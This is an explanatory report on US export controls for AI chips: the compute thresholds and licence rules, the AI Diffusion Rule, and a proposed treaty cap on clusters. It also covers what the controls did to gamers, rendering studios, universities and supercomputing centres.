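BIS's reason for exempting recommender systems would seem to apply at least as well to rendering a cartoon or forecasting rain, which need not involve AI. Yet in its summary of the rule, BIS names recommender systems as the only exempt kind of work and does not mention rendering, scientific computing or universities. Unless a more detailed provision covers its work, a Chinese film studio above the limit would have to rely on its supplier's licence application, while a shopping site running a recommender would not. The difference may reflect scale, since shops and social networks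 run recommenders on very large numbers of chips every day, whereas few studios would ever reach 12,000,000 TPP.

### Five more countries

The same rule requires a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of a cluster's size or whether it has remote customers. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

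The exemption for American buyers also covers their foreign subsidiaries if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while the University of São Paulo may need one to buy a single server. A Brazilian researcher can rent the chips from the American company, but cannot choose or modify the hardware and depends on the company's prices.

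The government also wants the five countries, and others, to police diversion themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. A university could lose access to chips because its government failed to stop smuggling that the university had no part in.

### Three other ways to limit a cluster

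Executive Order 14110 only required owners to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second. The order did not specify the bit length of the numbers, which affects how many chips it takes to reach that threshold. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so reaching 10^20 takes about 101,000 H100s. At 8 bits, each chip is twice as fast, so about 50,600 are enough.

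This ambiguity mattered for Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI started in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. At 16 bits, these chips together perform 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1% below the reporting threshold of 10^20, but at 8 bits they perform almost twice the threshold. Chips that can calculate with 4-bit numbers made the problem worse. About 7,100 B300s reach the threshold at 4 bits, though their combined TPP equals that of only 25,300 H100s. TPP avoids most of this problem because it multiplies speed by bit length.

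In September 2024, BIS proposed permanent reporting rules that would have raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and excluded the sparsity shortcut from the count. The rules were still not final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The AI Diffusion Rule of the same month would have limited how many chips buyers and countries could acquire. It put countries in three groups. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, had the easiest access. China and other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. All other countries received allowances, which Hogan Lovells gave in units of total processing performance (TPP).

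A buyer in this middle group could obtain up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence. The buyer had to certify that its total purchases from all suppliers were within this allowance. A single shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 202 H100s, also required advance notice to BIS. The White House said at the time that most chip orders, especially those from universities and research organisations, would fit within the allowance.

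Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national total of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 49,900 H100s. BIS would presume approval until a country reached that total and presume denial afterwards. A government could get its total doubled by giving suitable security assurances. A university that needed a large machine could therefore find that commercial data centres had already used up its country's total.

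Cloud companies could apply for separate approval to build data centres abroad. Those from the partner countries could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the partner group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The number of H100s these percentages allowed depended on the company's total AI computing power.

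BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In one respect, the rule was more generous to a Brazilian university than the current system is, because the university could have bought hundreds of H100s a year with a certificate and may now need a licence for even one. A Swiss or Polish university is better off under the current system, because its country was in the middle group but is not among the five that BIS has added.

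The lowest limit comes from a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, and want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop AI development from advancing towards systems much smarter than humans. Their treaty would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Owners could still have bigger clusters inside them, but inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips.

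Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary eight-GPU servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their combined TPP is:

16 × 15,824 = 253,184

That is about one forty-seventh of the amount in the November 2026 rule. Alongside the chip limit, the proposal would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s working at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 24 days but would take nearly seven years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored owner could therefore break the approval rule within a month but would struggle to complete a prohibited run. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% efficiency, reaching the lower limit would take about a week and reaching the higher one about two years.

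Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, so they chose low figures. They expect the figures to change during negotiations.

| Limit | Figure | H100-equivalents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access for companies from China and other listed countries | More than 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | In force |
| Executive Order 14110, reporting of clusters | 10^20 operations per second | About 101,000 at 16 bits; 50,600 at 8 bits; 25,300 at 4 bits | Revoked January 2025 |
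| AI Diffusion Rule, notice of a single shipment | 3,200,000 TPP | 202 | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance for one buyer | 26,900,000 TPP | 1,700 | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, national total for 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 TPP | 49,900 | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| Proposed treaty, clusters outside monitored facilities | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Proposal |

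### A small render farm

A rendering company with 12 machines, each containing four RTX 4090s, would have 48 cards with a combined TPP of 253,680, or just over 16 H100-equivalents. If the company is in California, none of the limits in the table applies to it. It can buy more cards without a licence and render for Chinese studios.

If the company is Malaysian, it can also serve Chinese studios, because its whole farm amounts to about 2% of the remote-access limit. Buying the cards is harder, because a supplier would have to check whether the new licence requirement for Malaysia covers the order or whether an exception for consumer chips applies, regardless of the farm's size. A farm that uses only CPUs would not need this check.

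Under the proposed treaty, the same farm would be slightly too large to operate without monitoring if gaming cards counted as AI chips. The limit would be 47 RTX 4090s, or 37 of the newer RTX 5090s, which have a TPP of about 6,700 each. Scher and colleagues describe AI chips as "expensive and specialized", which fits an H100 much better than a card sold to gamers. But if negotiators excluded gaming cards completely, a developer could assemble a large cluster from them. Including them would require inspectors at many rendering companies.

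### A university cluster

In 2024, Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s for academic AI research, with a TPP of about 4.7 million. The university needed no export licence to buy it because the cluster is in the United States. If Princeton moved the whole cluster abroad and rented all of it to Chinese companies, it would use 40% of the remote-access limit. The cluster's 8-bit performance was 0.6% of the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110.

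Most university clusters are probably in a similar position. The Australian institutions in the survey described earlier averaged 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users. At that rate, an institution with 1,000 active users whose GPUs were all H100s would have a total TPP of 5.6 million, less than half the limit. In practice, many of the GPUs are older or weaker.

The licence requirements depend on where the university is. If a university in Singapore wanted a cluster like Princeton's, its supplier would need a licence even if the university never gave outsiders access, whereas a Swiss university's supplier would not. A university in Wuhan would need a licence for even one H100, and the 12,000,000 TPP limit would matter to it only if it wanted to rent time abroad.

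Under the proposed treaty, every project on the cluster would run under monitoring, including those unrelated to AI, because the cluster's 300 H100-equivalents are almost 19 times what owners could keep outside a monitored facility.

### A national supercomputer

Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer in Lugano, has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation and speed. MeteoSwiss uses part of it for weather forecasts, and scientists use it for AI, climate models and simulations of materials. Alps has a total TPP of about 170 million, 14 times the remote-access limit.

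The machine does not necessarily need a licence under the November 2026 rule, because the limit applies only to what a data centre provides to companies from the listed countries. An operator can own any number of chips that serve other customers. For Alps, 758 GPUs would be about 7% of the machine. If a Chinese climate institute received more than 758 for a joint project, and if BIS treated a public research centre like any other data centre, the change of use could require a licence. The project's scientific purpose might help the application but would not obviously remove the need for a licence.

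Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the supercomputing centre would have had difficulty buying a replacement of the same size. Switzerland was in the middle group of countries, where 10,752 H100-equivalents are more than six years of one buyer's allowance. The centre would have needed a licence or another approval, and its order would have used more than a fifth of Switzerland's three-year total.

Executive Order 14110 set a much higher threshold. At 8 bits, Alps performs about 2.1 × 10^19 operations per second, roughly a fifth of the level that required reporting. Even El Capitan, the supercomputer that the US government uses to simulate nuclear weapons, falls below the threshold, with 44,544 AMD accelerators and a peak of about 8.7 × 10^19 at 8 bits. The order would therefore have required reports from the largest AI companies but not for El Capitan, which was the fastest machine in the world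 at 64-bit arithmetic when it opened in 2024.

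## What happened to gamers, artists and render farms?

The best-documented effect of AI chip controls on ordinary buyers is the jump in Chinese prices for the RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card when BIS revised its rules in October 2023. Asking prices more than doubled within days, then eased. By the end of the year, Nvidia had released a slightly slower card for China at the 4090's original price. News coverage from those weeks focused on prices and gamers and included little about people who render for a living, so estimates of the effect on artists and render farms depend mainly on the cards' specifications.

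### From the announcement to the deadline

BIS announced the new rule on October 17, 2023, and Nvidia told investors that the RTX 4090 exceeded its performance limit. PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China* noted that a gaming card was on the list for the first time, alongside data-centre products such as the H100 and the L40. The licence requirement also covered dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Nvidia could still apply for licences, but it warned that the government might refuse them or take a long time to decide.

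By October 20, some sellers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, were asking as much as 29,000 yuan for the card, according to a Bloomberg report in TechCentral. That was 2.2 times the Chinese launch price of 12,999 yuan. It was also nearly $4,000 at that week's exchange rate, against a US list price of $1,599, but the Chinese launch price is a fairer comparison because Chinese prices include 13% value-added tax and US list prices include no tax. Some shops withdrew the card, although buyers could still find complete PCs that contained one.

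The rule took effect on November 17, after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies about 30 days to prepare. BIS explained in the same document that delaying its 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. A month was long enough to stockpile graphics cards. Nvidia reportedly rushed as many RTX 4090s as it could to Chinese customers before the deadline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*.

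About a week after the announcement, Nvidia told investors in a second filing that the government had brought the start date forward to that day. The filing named five data-centre products but not the RTX 4090. The technology site TechSpot took the omission as a sign that the card was exempt. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 4090 might not be banned in China* did too, and expected Chinese prices to fall.

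That reading was wrong because the filing's phrase about products designed or marketed for data centres determined only which products lost their 30-day delay. The RTX 4090 was too powerful for the rule's consumer exemption, so it still needed a licence from November 17. Until then, exporters could keep sending the card to China, though they could no longer send the A800.

After the deadline, exporters could still use the NAC licence exception for the RTX 4090. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* allows only one end user per notification, and BIS returns any notification that names more. A studio ordering 50 cards for its own artists can meet that condition, but a distributor supplying thousands of unknown gamers would struggle to. Nvidia removed the RTX 4090 from its Chinese website, as did Galax, a company that builds cards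 around Nvidia's chips.

### Gaming cards rebuilt for AI

Some of the cards that arrived before the deadline were rebuilt for servers and never went to gamers. In November 2023 a user of Tieba, a Chinese discussion forum, visited a factory where workers were moving the processors and memory from new RTX 4090s onto smaller circuit boards. They fitted each board with a slim cooler that blows hot air out of the back of the case. The rebuilt cards took up two expansion slots, compared with as many as four for gaming versions, so four or more could fit in one server. The leftover boards and coolers sometimes sold for less than $50.

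Leaked photographs showed pallets of cards from several brands, and Tom's Hardware described the factory as one of many. This is good evidence that AI buyers wanted the RTX 4090, but it doesn't show what share of the cards they took. The factory had reportedly received its stock before the restriction began, so the imports were lawful, although the article's title suggests otherwise. Chinese workshops later doubled the card's memory to 48 gigabytes, which made it more useful for running large language models.

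The 30-day delay may have helped AI companies more than gamers. A business that expects to earn money from cards can buy a pallet of them at short notice, while most gamers buy one card every few years.

### The RTX 4090 D

Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D in China on December 28, 2023, for 12,999 yuan, the same launch price as the original RTX 4090. It had the same 24 gigabytes of memory and the same memory bandwidth, but 10.9% fewer general-purpose cores and 10.9% fewer active ray-tracing units, which calculate how light travels through a scene.

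Early Chinese reviews found the RTX 4090 D about 5% slower than the original in games at high resolution. For rendering, the core counts give an upper limit on the slowdown. If a program's speed depends entirely on the number of cores, and both cards run at the same clock speed, the new card works at 89.1% of the original's speed. A frame that took 60 minutes would take about 67, and a farm would need 113 of the new cards to match 100 of the old ones. The true loss is probably smaller, because programs also spend time loading scenes and reading memory, which the change did not slow down.

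The October price rise was a much bigger problem for anyone who had to buy then. A studio with 130,000 yuan could buy ten RTX 4090s at the launch price but only four at 29,000 yuan each. If it could wait until January and find the new card at its official price, it could buy ten, with the rendering power of about nine RTX 4090s.

### How much of this did the rule cause?

The restriction is only one possible cause of the price rises. Buyers and exporters stockpiled cards before it began, AI companies wanted the same cards regardless of the restriction, and Nvidia decided how many to make and where to send them. Prices that Tom's Hardware collected in late November 2023, about a week after the deadline, help separate these causes a little.

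| Card and market | Price | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, China | Over $2,700 | At least 69% above the US list price |
| RTX 4090, United States, before the Black Friday sales | $2,000 | 25% above list price |
| RTX 4090, United States, cheapest during the sales | $1,670 | 4% above list price |
| RTX 4090, Europe | Not given | 17% |
| RTX 3090, China | $986 | 40% above its earlier retail price |

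The rule almost certainly triggered the jump in October, because prices moved within three days of the announcement and rose much more in China than anywhere else. But 29,000 yuan was the asking price four weeks before anyone needed a licence, so it reflected what sellers expected to happen. By late November, with the requirement in force, the Chinese price was about a third below that peak but still around 50% above the Chinese launch price. The peak and the November price are not strictly comparable, because the peak is the highest price any seller asked and the November price is a more general level.

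The card's price rose outside China, although the restriction alone should have lowered it by leaving Nvidia more cards to sell in other countries. The rule may have raised prices indirectly, since the rush of shipments to China may have left less stock for other countries, and traders had a good reason to buy cards in America and resell them in China. Growing demand from AI developers would have pushed prices up even without the rule.

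The older RTX 3090 has a TPP of roughly 2,270 and needed no licence, yet its price in China rose by 40%. It has 24 gigabytes of memory, like the RTX 4090, so it was an obvious substitute for both AI work and rendering. If buyers turned to it because of the restriction, the rule raised the price of a card it did not cover, and subtracting the RTX 3090's increase from the RTX 4090's would understate the rule's effect on the RTX 4090's price. If AI demand was already raising the price of every card with that much memory, it also caused part of the RTX 4090's rise, and the subtraction would give a reasonable estimate.

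Nvidia's own choices also mattered. The company used the same die design in the RTX 4090 and in the L40S, a data-centre card that sold for several times as much, so it could make more profit from a die by putting it in an L40S than in a gaming card. It told investors that strong worldwide demand would prevent any meaningful short-term loss from the restriction. It could have sought licences for the RTX 4090 or used the NAC exception, but it chose to design a card that needed neither. In late 2024 Nvidia reportedly stopped making the RTX 4090 to prepare for its successor, and prices climbed again, including in countries that had never faced a restriction.

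Asking prices are weak evidence for all of this. TweakTown wrote that prices had doubled and tripled, and TechSpot that Chinese gamers were paying up to four times the list price, but neither gave the number of sales. A seller who is unsure of getting more stock may post a very high price and sell nothing. Even a complete record of sales would not show whether the buyer was a gamer, an animator or an AI factory. A better test would compare daily sales and prices of restricted and unrestricted cards, in China and in neighbouring markets, starting several months before the announcement. This could show when the effect began and roughly how large it was, but finding out which buyers could not get cards would still take separate evidence.

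### Artists, studios and streamed games

A gamer who could not afford an RTX 4090 had reasonable alternatives that run current games well. Nvidia's next card down, the RTX 4080, needed no licence, and demand in China shifted partly to AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX.

3D artists had less choice. Several popular rendering programs, including V-Ray GPU, worked only on Nvidia's cards at the time, so an artist who switched to AMD might also have had to switch software. Memory also limited their options, because a GPU renders fastest when the whole scene fits in its memory, and a detailed film scene can exceed the RTX 4080's 16 gigabytes. For those scenes, that left the RTX 3090, whose price had gone up by 40%.

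Companies that keep their cards in data centres lost more performance than desktop users did. Render services and game-streaming companies often use server cards such as the L40, which Nvidia sold largely for graphics. The consumer exemption did not cover these cards. Nvidia's replacement for China, the L20, performs about 60 trillion 32-bit operations per second, compared with about 90 trillion for the L40. Operators that bought it got about a third less graphics power per card, while desktop users who bought an RTX 4090 D lost at most a ninth.

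Large Chinese studios could avoid these limits by renting restricted chips abroad, and they can still do so below the threshold set by the November 2026 rule. But a studio that rents must upload its scene files, which can be very large, and a client may not allow unreleased film material to leave the country. A freelancer with one workstation can also rent, but would then pay for every test image.

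None of the five news articles from 2023 contains figures on studios, freelance artists, render services or game-streaming companies. The hourly prices of Chinese render services, such as Fox Renderfarm in Shenzhen, would be useful evidence. If the restriction made rendering more expensive, those prices should have risen after October 2023 compared with prices at similar services in Europe.

### Later cards for the Chinese market

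Nvidia changed its approach with its next generation. The RTX 5090 D went on sale in China in early 2025 for 16,499 yuan. It had the same number of general-purpose cores and the same 32 gigabytes of memory as the RTX 5090, but Nvidia lowered its peak AI speed by 29%, which gave it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,750. Games and rendering software lost little performance, except in AI features such as noise removal.

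The US government then began to limit memory bandwidth. After the April 2025 letter about the H20, Intel reportedly told Chinese customers that chips with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more would need a licence. The RTX 5090 D has a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. Nvidia reportedly stopped supplying it. In August 2025, Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 D V2, with a bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s and 24 gigabytes of memory, at the same price of 16,499 yuan.

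Nvidia cut eight gigabytes of memory from the card to comply with a bandwidth limit meant for AI chips. The loss makes little difference to gamers today. It is worse for an artist with a 28-gigabyte scene than the 11% cut in cores on the RTX 4090 D, because the scene no longer fits on the card. The artist has to simplify it or let the program fetch data from the computer's main memory, which is much slower.

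Nvidia also made a workstation-class card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, with a bandwidth just under 1,400 GB/s. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told the country's largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the card, as part of an effort to move them to Chinese chips. Customs officers also reportedly tightened their checks on Nvidia imports that autumn. The instruction went to companies that wanted the card for AI, but a design studio hoping to buy one could also suffer if Nvidia made fewer of them or customs delayed them.

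### Prices and paperwork in 2026

Top gaming cards are still getting more expensive, but export rules explain little of the latest rise. Colorful, Galax and other card makers raised the price of the RTX 5090 by up to $550 and the RTX 5080 by up to $450 in November 2026, according to TecStudio's *Fabricantes da Nvidia sobem preço das RTX 50 em novembro* (2026). Those increases equal about 28% and 45% of the cards' US launch prices of $1,999 and $999. The RTX 5080 had the larger increase relative to its launch price, even though it has a TPP of about 3,600 and needs no licence. A more likely cause is a shortage of memory chips, which AI data centres buy in huge quantities.

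American buyers have begun to encounter the controls in shops. *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (Morales, 2026) described a form that the US retailer required RTX 5090 buyers to sign. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* traced the story to a Reddit post by one customer, who had bought a complete PC. The form asked for the buyer's address and photo ID, where the card would be installed and how it would be used, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026). It had no space for the card's serial number, so investigators who found a smuggled card could not use the form to trace the buyer.

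Micro Center's form for RTX 5090 buyers follows federal advice on preventing diversion, but no federal rule seems to require it, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). The shop's policy is stricter than the law. Micro Center refuses to sell to anyone who plans to take the card out of the United States, whatever the destination, but the law normally lets an animator who moves to Germany take an RTX 5090 along without a licence.

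### Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand

The November 2026 rule raises the same problem for gamers and artists in five more countries. Most gaming cards, such as the RTX 5080, still need no licence because their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are above that threshold, so they require one unless a licence exception applies.

The obvious candidate is the licence exception ACA, which lets exporters send powerful consumer chips to countries such as Saudi Arabia without notifying BIS. The 2024 version of ACA covered only certain groups of countries, and the five were not among them because exporters did not yet need a licence to supply them. If BIS has not since added them, a Brazilian shop's supplier now needs an individual licence for every order of RTX 5090s. If it has, the supplier only needs to record the exception in its customs filing.

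The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not mention gaming cards in its summary of the rule, but the rule amends the part of the regulations that contains the exceptions. Extending the exception would be consistent with BIS's earlier policy, since it would be odd to treat a gaming card bound for Singapore more strictly than one bound for Saudi Arabia. However, BIS chose the five countries because of smuggling, and gaming cards are small, valuable and easy to resell. Exporters would need to check the amended text to know whether the exception applies.

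Buyers would not avoid the requirement by ordering from a factory in Asia. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to chips made abroad with American technology. A card shipped from a Chinese assembly plant to São Paulo can need US permission even if it never passes through the United States.

The exemption for American-owned buyers could also put locally owned studios at a disadvantage. If ACA does not apply, an American company's animation studio in Kuala Lumpur could buy RTX 5090s without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned competitor would have to wait for one. The competitor could buy the RTX 5080 immediately, but that card has 16 gigabytes of memory, half as much as the RTX 5090. Nvidia could also offer artists in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil the RTX 5090 D V2, a 24-gigabyte card it designed for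 China, because that card's TPP is below 4,800.

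## What happened to scientists and universities?

US chip controls have made it harder for universities in China to buy new accelerators, but nobody has measured how much research the controls have prevented. Most scientists elsewhere need no licence, and their main limit is money. In 2025 Swiss politicians and organisations warned of serious losses to research from a rule that BIS never enforced. A scientist may encounter the controls when buying chips, renting time on them, working with foreign students and visitors, or sharing a machine with a partner abroad.

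### Buying and renting

A supplier needs a US licence to sell an H100 to a university in Wuhan and, since November 2026, to most universities in Brazil or Singapore. The requirement can also apply to a Chinese institution's sites abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates this rule to November 2023. Xiamen University, for example, has a branch campus in Malaysia. If BIS regards the campus as part of the Chinese university, suppliers have needed a licence to sell it H100s since 2023, three years longer than suppliers to nearby Malaysian universities.

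Renting is less restricted. The November 2026 rule requires a licence only when a foreign data centre provides Chinese customers with more than about 758 H100s' worth of computing power. A group that simulates proteins on a dozen rented GPUs is far below that threshold. Some research cannot easily move abroad because of data rules. For example, a Shanghai hospital that wants to analyse patients' scans on a machine in Tokyo also has to comply with Chinese limits on sending such data out of the country.

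### Foreign students and visitors

If an American university gives controlled technical information or source code to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule applies to a Chinese doctoral student on a visa, but not to a green-card holder.

The regulations distinguish between using a chip and receiving the technology behind it. They control information needed to develop, produce or "use" a product, and they define "use" as all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A Chinese student who trains a language model on Princeton's H100s learns only how to operate them, which does not meet that definition. Giving the student Nvidia's confidential manufacturing plans would transfer controlled information.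 The regulations also exclude research that scientists are free to publish, which covers most academic work.

In its 2023 chip rule, BIS exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirements. It also invited comments until December 18, 2023 on whether the requirements should apply to deemed exports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The exemption appears to be still in force, so universities do not face a licence requirement for foreign students who use campus accelerators, though they may fear one. Older controls on chipmaking technology can still affect an engineering department, for instance if a foreign student needs a factory's confidential design files.

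Research institutions may nevertheless be more cautious than the law requires. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory in California, tells its staff to watch for activities involving advanced chips, parts for supercomputers, and process design kits, which are the files a chip factory gives to designers. Staff should contact the export office if such work involves China, Hong Kong, Macau or another country in Country Group D, a broad category that also includes Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. A physicist planning a joint project may therefore need advice even if the project turns out not to need a licence. There are no published figures on how many projects this has delayed, or how many scientists have avoided such partners to save themselves the trouble.

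### Supercomputing centres on US restricted lists

The US restricted some of China's largest scientific computers long before it introduced the AI chip controls. In 2015 it put the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on its Entity List, linking them to work on nuclear explosives. Organisations on the list generally cannot receive American goods or technology without a licence. In 2021 the US added the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, citing military modernisation. These centres also serve civilian scientists who model the climate, search for oil or simulate new materials.

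The Guangzhou centre's listing delayed an upgrade to its Tianhe-2 supercomputer but did not prevent it. Tianhe-2 was the fastest supercomputer in the world in 2015, and its operators planned to upgrade it with new Intel processors. After the US government refused to allow the sale, China's National University of Defense Technology designed a replacement accelerator, the Matrix-2000. By 2018 the upgraded machine performed 61.4 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second on the standard benchmark, up from 33.9 quadrillion. Scientists had to adapt their programs to an unfamiliar chip, and the benchmark does not measure how much of their time that took.

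The October 2022 rule added a restriction on supercomputers in China, whether or not their owners were on the list. It covered machines that could perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Exporters needed a licence for an item they knew was for such a machine, even if it was an ordinary component. Unlike TPP, this test measures the arithmetic that simulations use. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold using their matrix units, or about 2,900 using their ordinary 64-bit units.

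A foreign scientist can still write a paper with a colleague who uses one of these centres, and can exchange published data and open-source programs. But the scientist cannot freely send the centre a server, or confidential software that is subject to US export rules.

These listings may also have made Chinese computing harder to study. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which is based on a database of large AI machines, reports that announcements of new Chinese machines frequently led to US sanctions, which gave owners a reason to keep quiet. The number of Chinese systems added to the database fell in 2021 and 2022 before rising again in 2024. The chip controls cannot explain most of that fall, because they began only in October 2022. Secrecy may not explain it either, since the database's coverage stayed between 10% and 20% of China's estimated total performance. But because the database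 lacks at least 80% of the country's computing power, it could easily miss a shortage at universities.

### Effects on Chinese research

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the chip controls on the output, choice of topics or computing use of scientists in China. The available studies measure related things, and not all of them suggest serious harm.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* compared the GPU capacity that authors reported in papers at leading language-processing conferences. Of the papers with authors in China, 30.4% were in the top fifth for GPU capacity in their year, the highest share of any country. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates were also above the 20% that an even distribution would give. Chinese groups at these conferences therefore do not seem to have less hardware than their competitors.

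However, the comparison is a poor test of the controls. Large Chinese technology companies publish at the same conferences as universities, and some papers have co-authors abroad who may have provided the GPUs. A group that gave up a project for lack of hardware does not appear in the data. The choice of subject also affects the comparison, because work on large models, code and combined text and images tends to use more GPUs. Even a perfect ranking would show only how Chinese authors compared with others in the same year, so they could still have had much less computing power than they would have had without the controls.

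Estimates of the gap in chip performance do not measure lost research. A laboratory with slower chips can buy more of them, wait longer or run a smaller simulation, so its output does not necessarily fall in proportion to chip speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues concluded that the 2025 controls limited legal exports to a level of performance that Nvidia's unrestricted chips had passed in 2020, and that a later relaxation raised the limit to a level those chips had passed in 2024. They assumed that the controls worked and that companies not subject to them sold no comparable chips.

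Some researchers have looked for substitutes. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tested the CMP 170HX, a card that Nvidia made for mining Ethereum, to see whether discarded cards could ease the shortage in places such as mainland China. Ethereum mining depended heavily on fast memory, which is also useful for running language models. The tests covered 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic and how fast the card ran language models. The experiment suggests that hardware was scarce enough to make old mining cards interesting, but it does not show how many laboratories used them.

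Restrictions on AI software offer a partial comparison. OpenAI does not permit the use of ChatGPT in some countries, including China and Russia. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a program to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, partly by its frequent use of words such as "delve". They found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where it was unavailable than in those where it was permitted. The gap appeared before China had a major legal domestic chatbot. Scientists in restricted countries might have wanted ChatGPT more because they needed help with English, so the researchers also compared only Asian countries where English was not an official language. They again found higher use in the countries with restrictions.

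Getting round a block on a website is much easier than importing a rack of servers. The result may therefore be some evidence about rented accelerators, which scientists also reach over the internet, but it is little evidence about a university's ability to build its own cluster. Polishing an abstract also takes only a few seconds of computing, while a climate simulation may need a large machine for weeks.

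The effect of the controls is especially hard to measure in AI research because of their timing. They began in October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI laboratories everywhere changed their topics and tried to buy more GPUs. Molecular simulation would be a better field to study. Researchers could compare Chinese groups that relied on imported accelerators with those that used CPUs, before and after the controls began, and check whether groups in other countries followed the same pattern.

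### Warnings from Switzerland and Poland

Most of the public warnings about harm to science came from outside China, after the AI Diffusion Rule put Switzerland and Poland among the countries with limited allowances in January 2025. Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland* reported that Guy Parmelin, the Swiss economics minister, called the restriction an own goal for the United States. He pointed out that research at ETH Zurich, a university that relied heavily on Nvidia's chips, also led to innovations that mattered to Americans. The Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce said the same of ETH Zurich and its sister university in Lausanne, EPFL, in a March 2025 newsletter, and warned that limits would threaten innovation and technological collaboration.

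CH++, a Swiss non-profit that promotes science and technology, calculated in *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* that the country's three-year allowance came to about 16,500 modern AI chips a year. It argued that if each of the 20 largest Swiss companies used 500 GPUs, they would take up 60% of a year's allowance before universities or start-ups had bought any. Swissinfo mistakenly gave 16,500 as the total for all three years, which made the limit look three times as strict. The correct total was about 49,900 H100s.

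CH++'s example also leaves out an exception for small buyers. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, purchases by buyers of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards the national limit. Twenty companies with 500 H100s each could have used the exception and left the whole allowance for others. A Swiss or Polish university that wanted a cluster of 300 H100s could have used it too. The university would have had extra paperwork, but would not have had to compete with a bank for a share of the national total.

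The danger to national supercomputers was more realistic. Swissinfo noted that the rule would make the Swiss supercomputer Alps difficult to upgrade, because a replacement of the same size was too big for the small-buyer exception. Scientists from many Swiss institutions share Alps, so a delay would have affected people whose own universities could still buy chips freely.

Poland's losses are harder to judge, because the best-known objections were political and commercial, and no major Polish research body seems to have published an estimate of what it would lose. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would feel "bitterly" slighted as NATO members close to Russia. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry group, complained to BIS that the limits applied to only some European Union members.

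None of these losses happened under the caps. According to Freshfields' *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Notice of “High Probability” Enforcement* (2025), BIS announced on May 13, 2025, that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of the requirements would have taken effect. BIS called the rule overly bureaucratic and harmful to diplomatic relations. Some universities may have postponed or hurried orders during the four months of uncertainty because they expected the caps.

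### The supercomputer dispute of 1985

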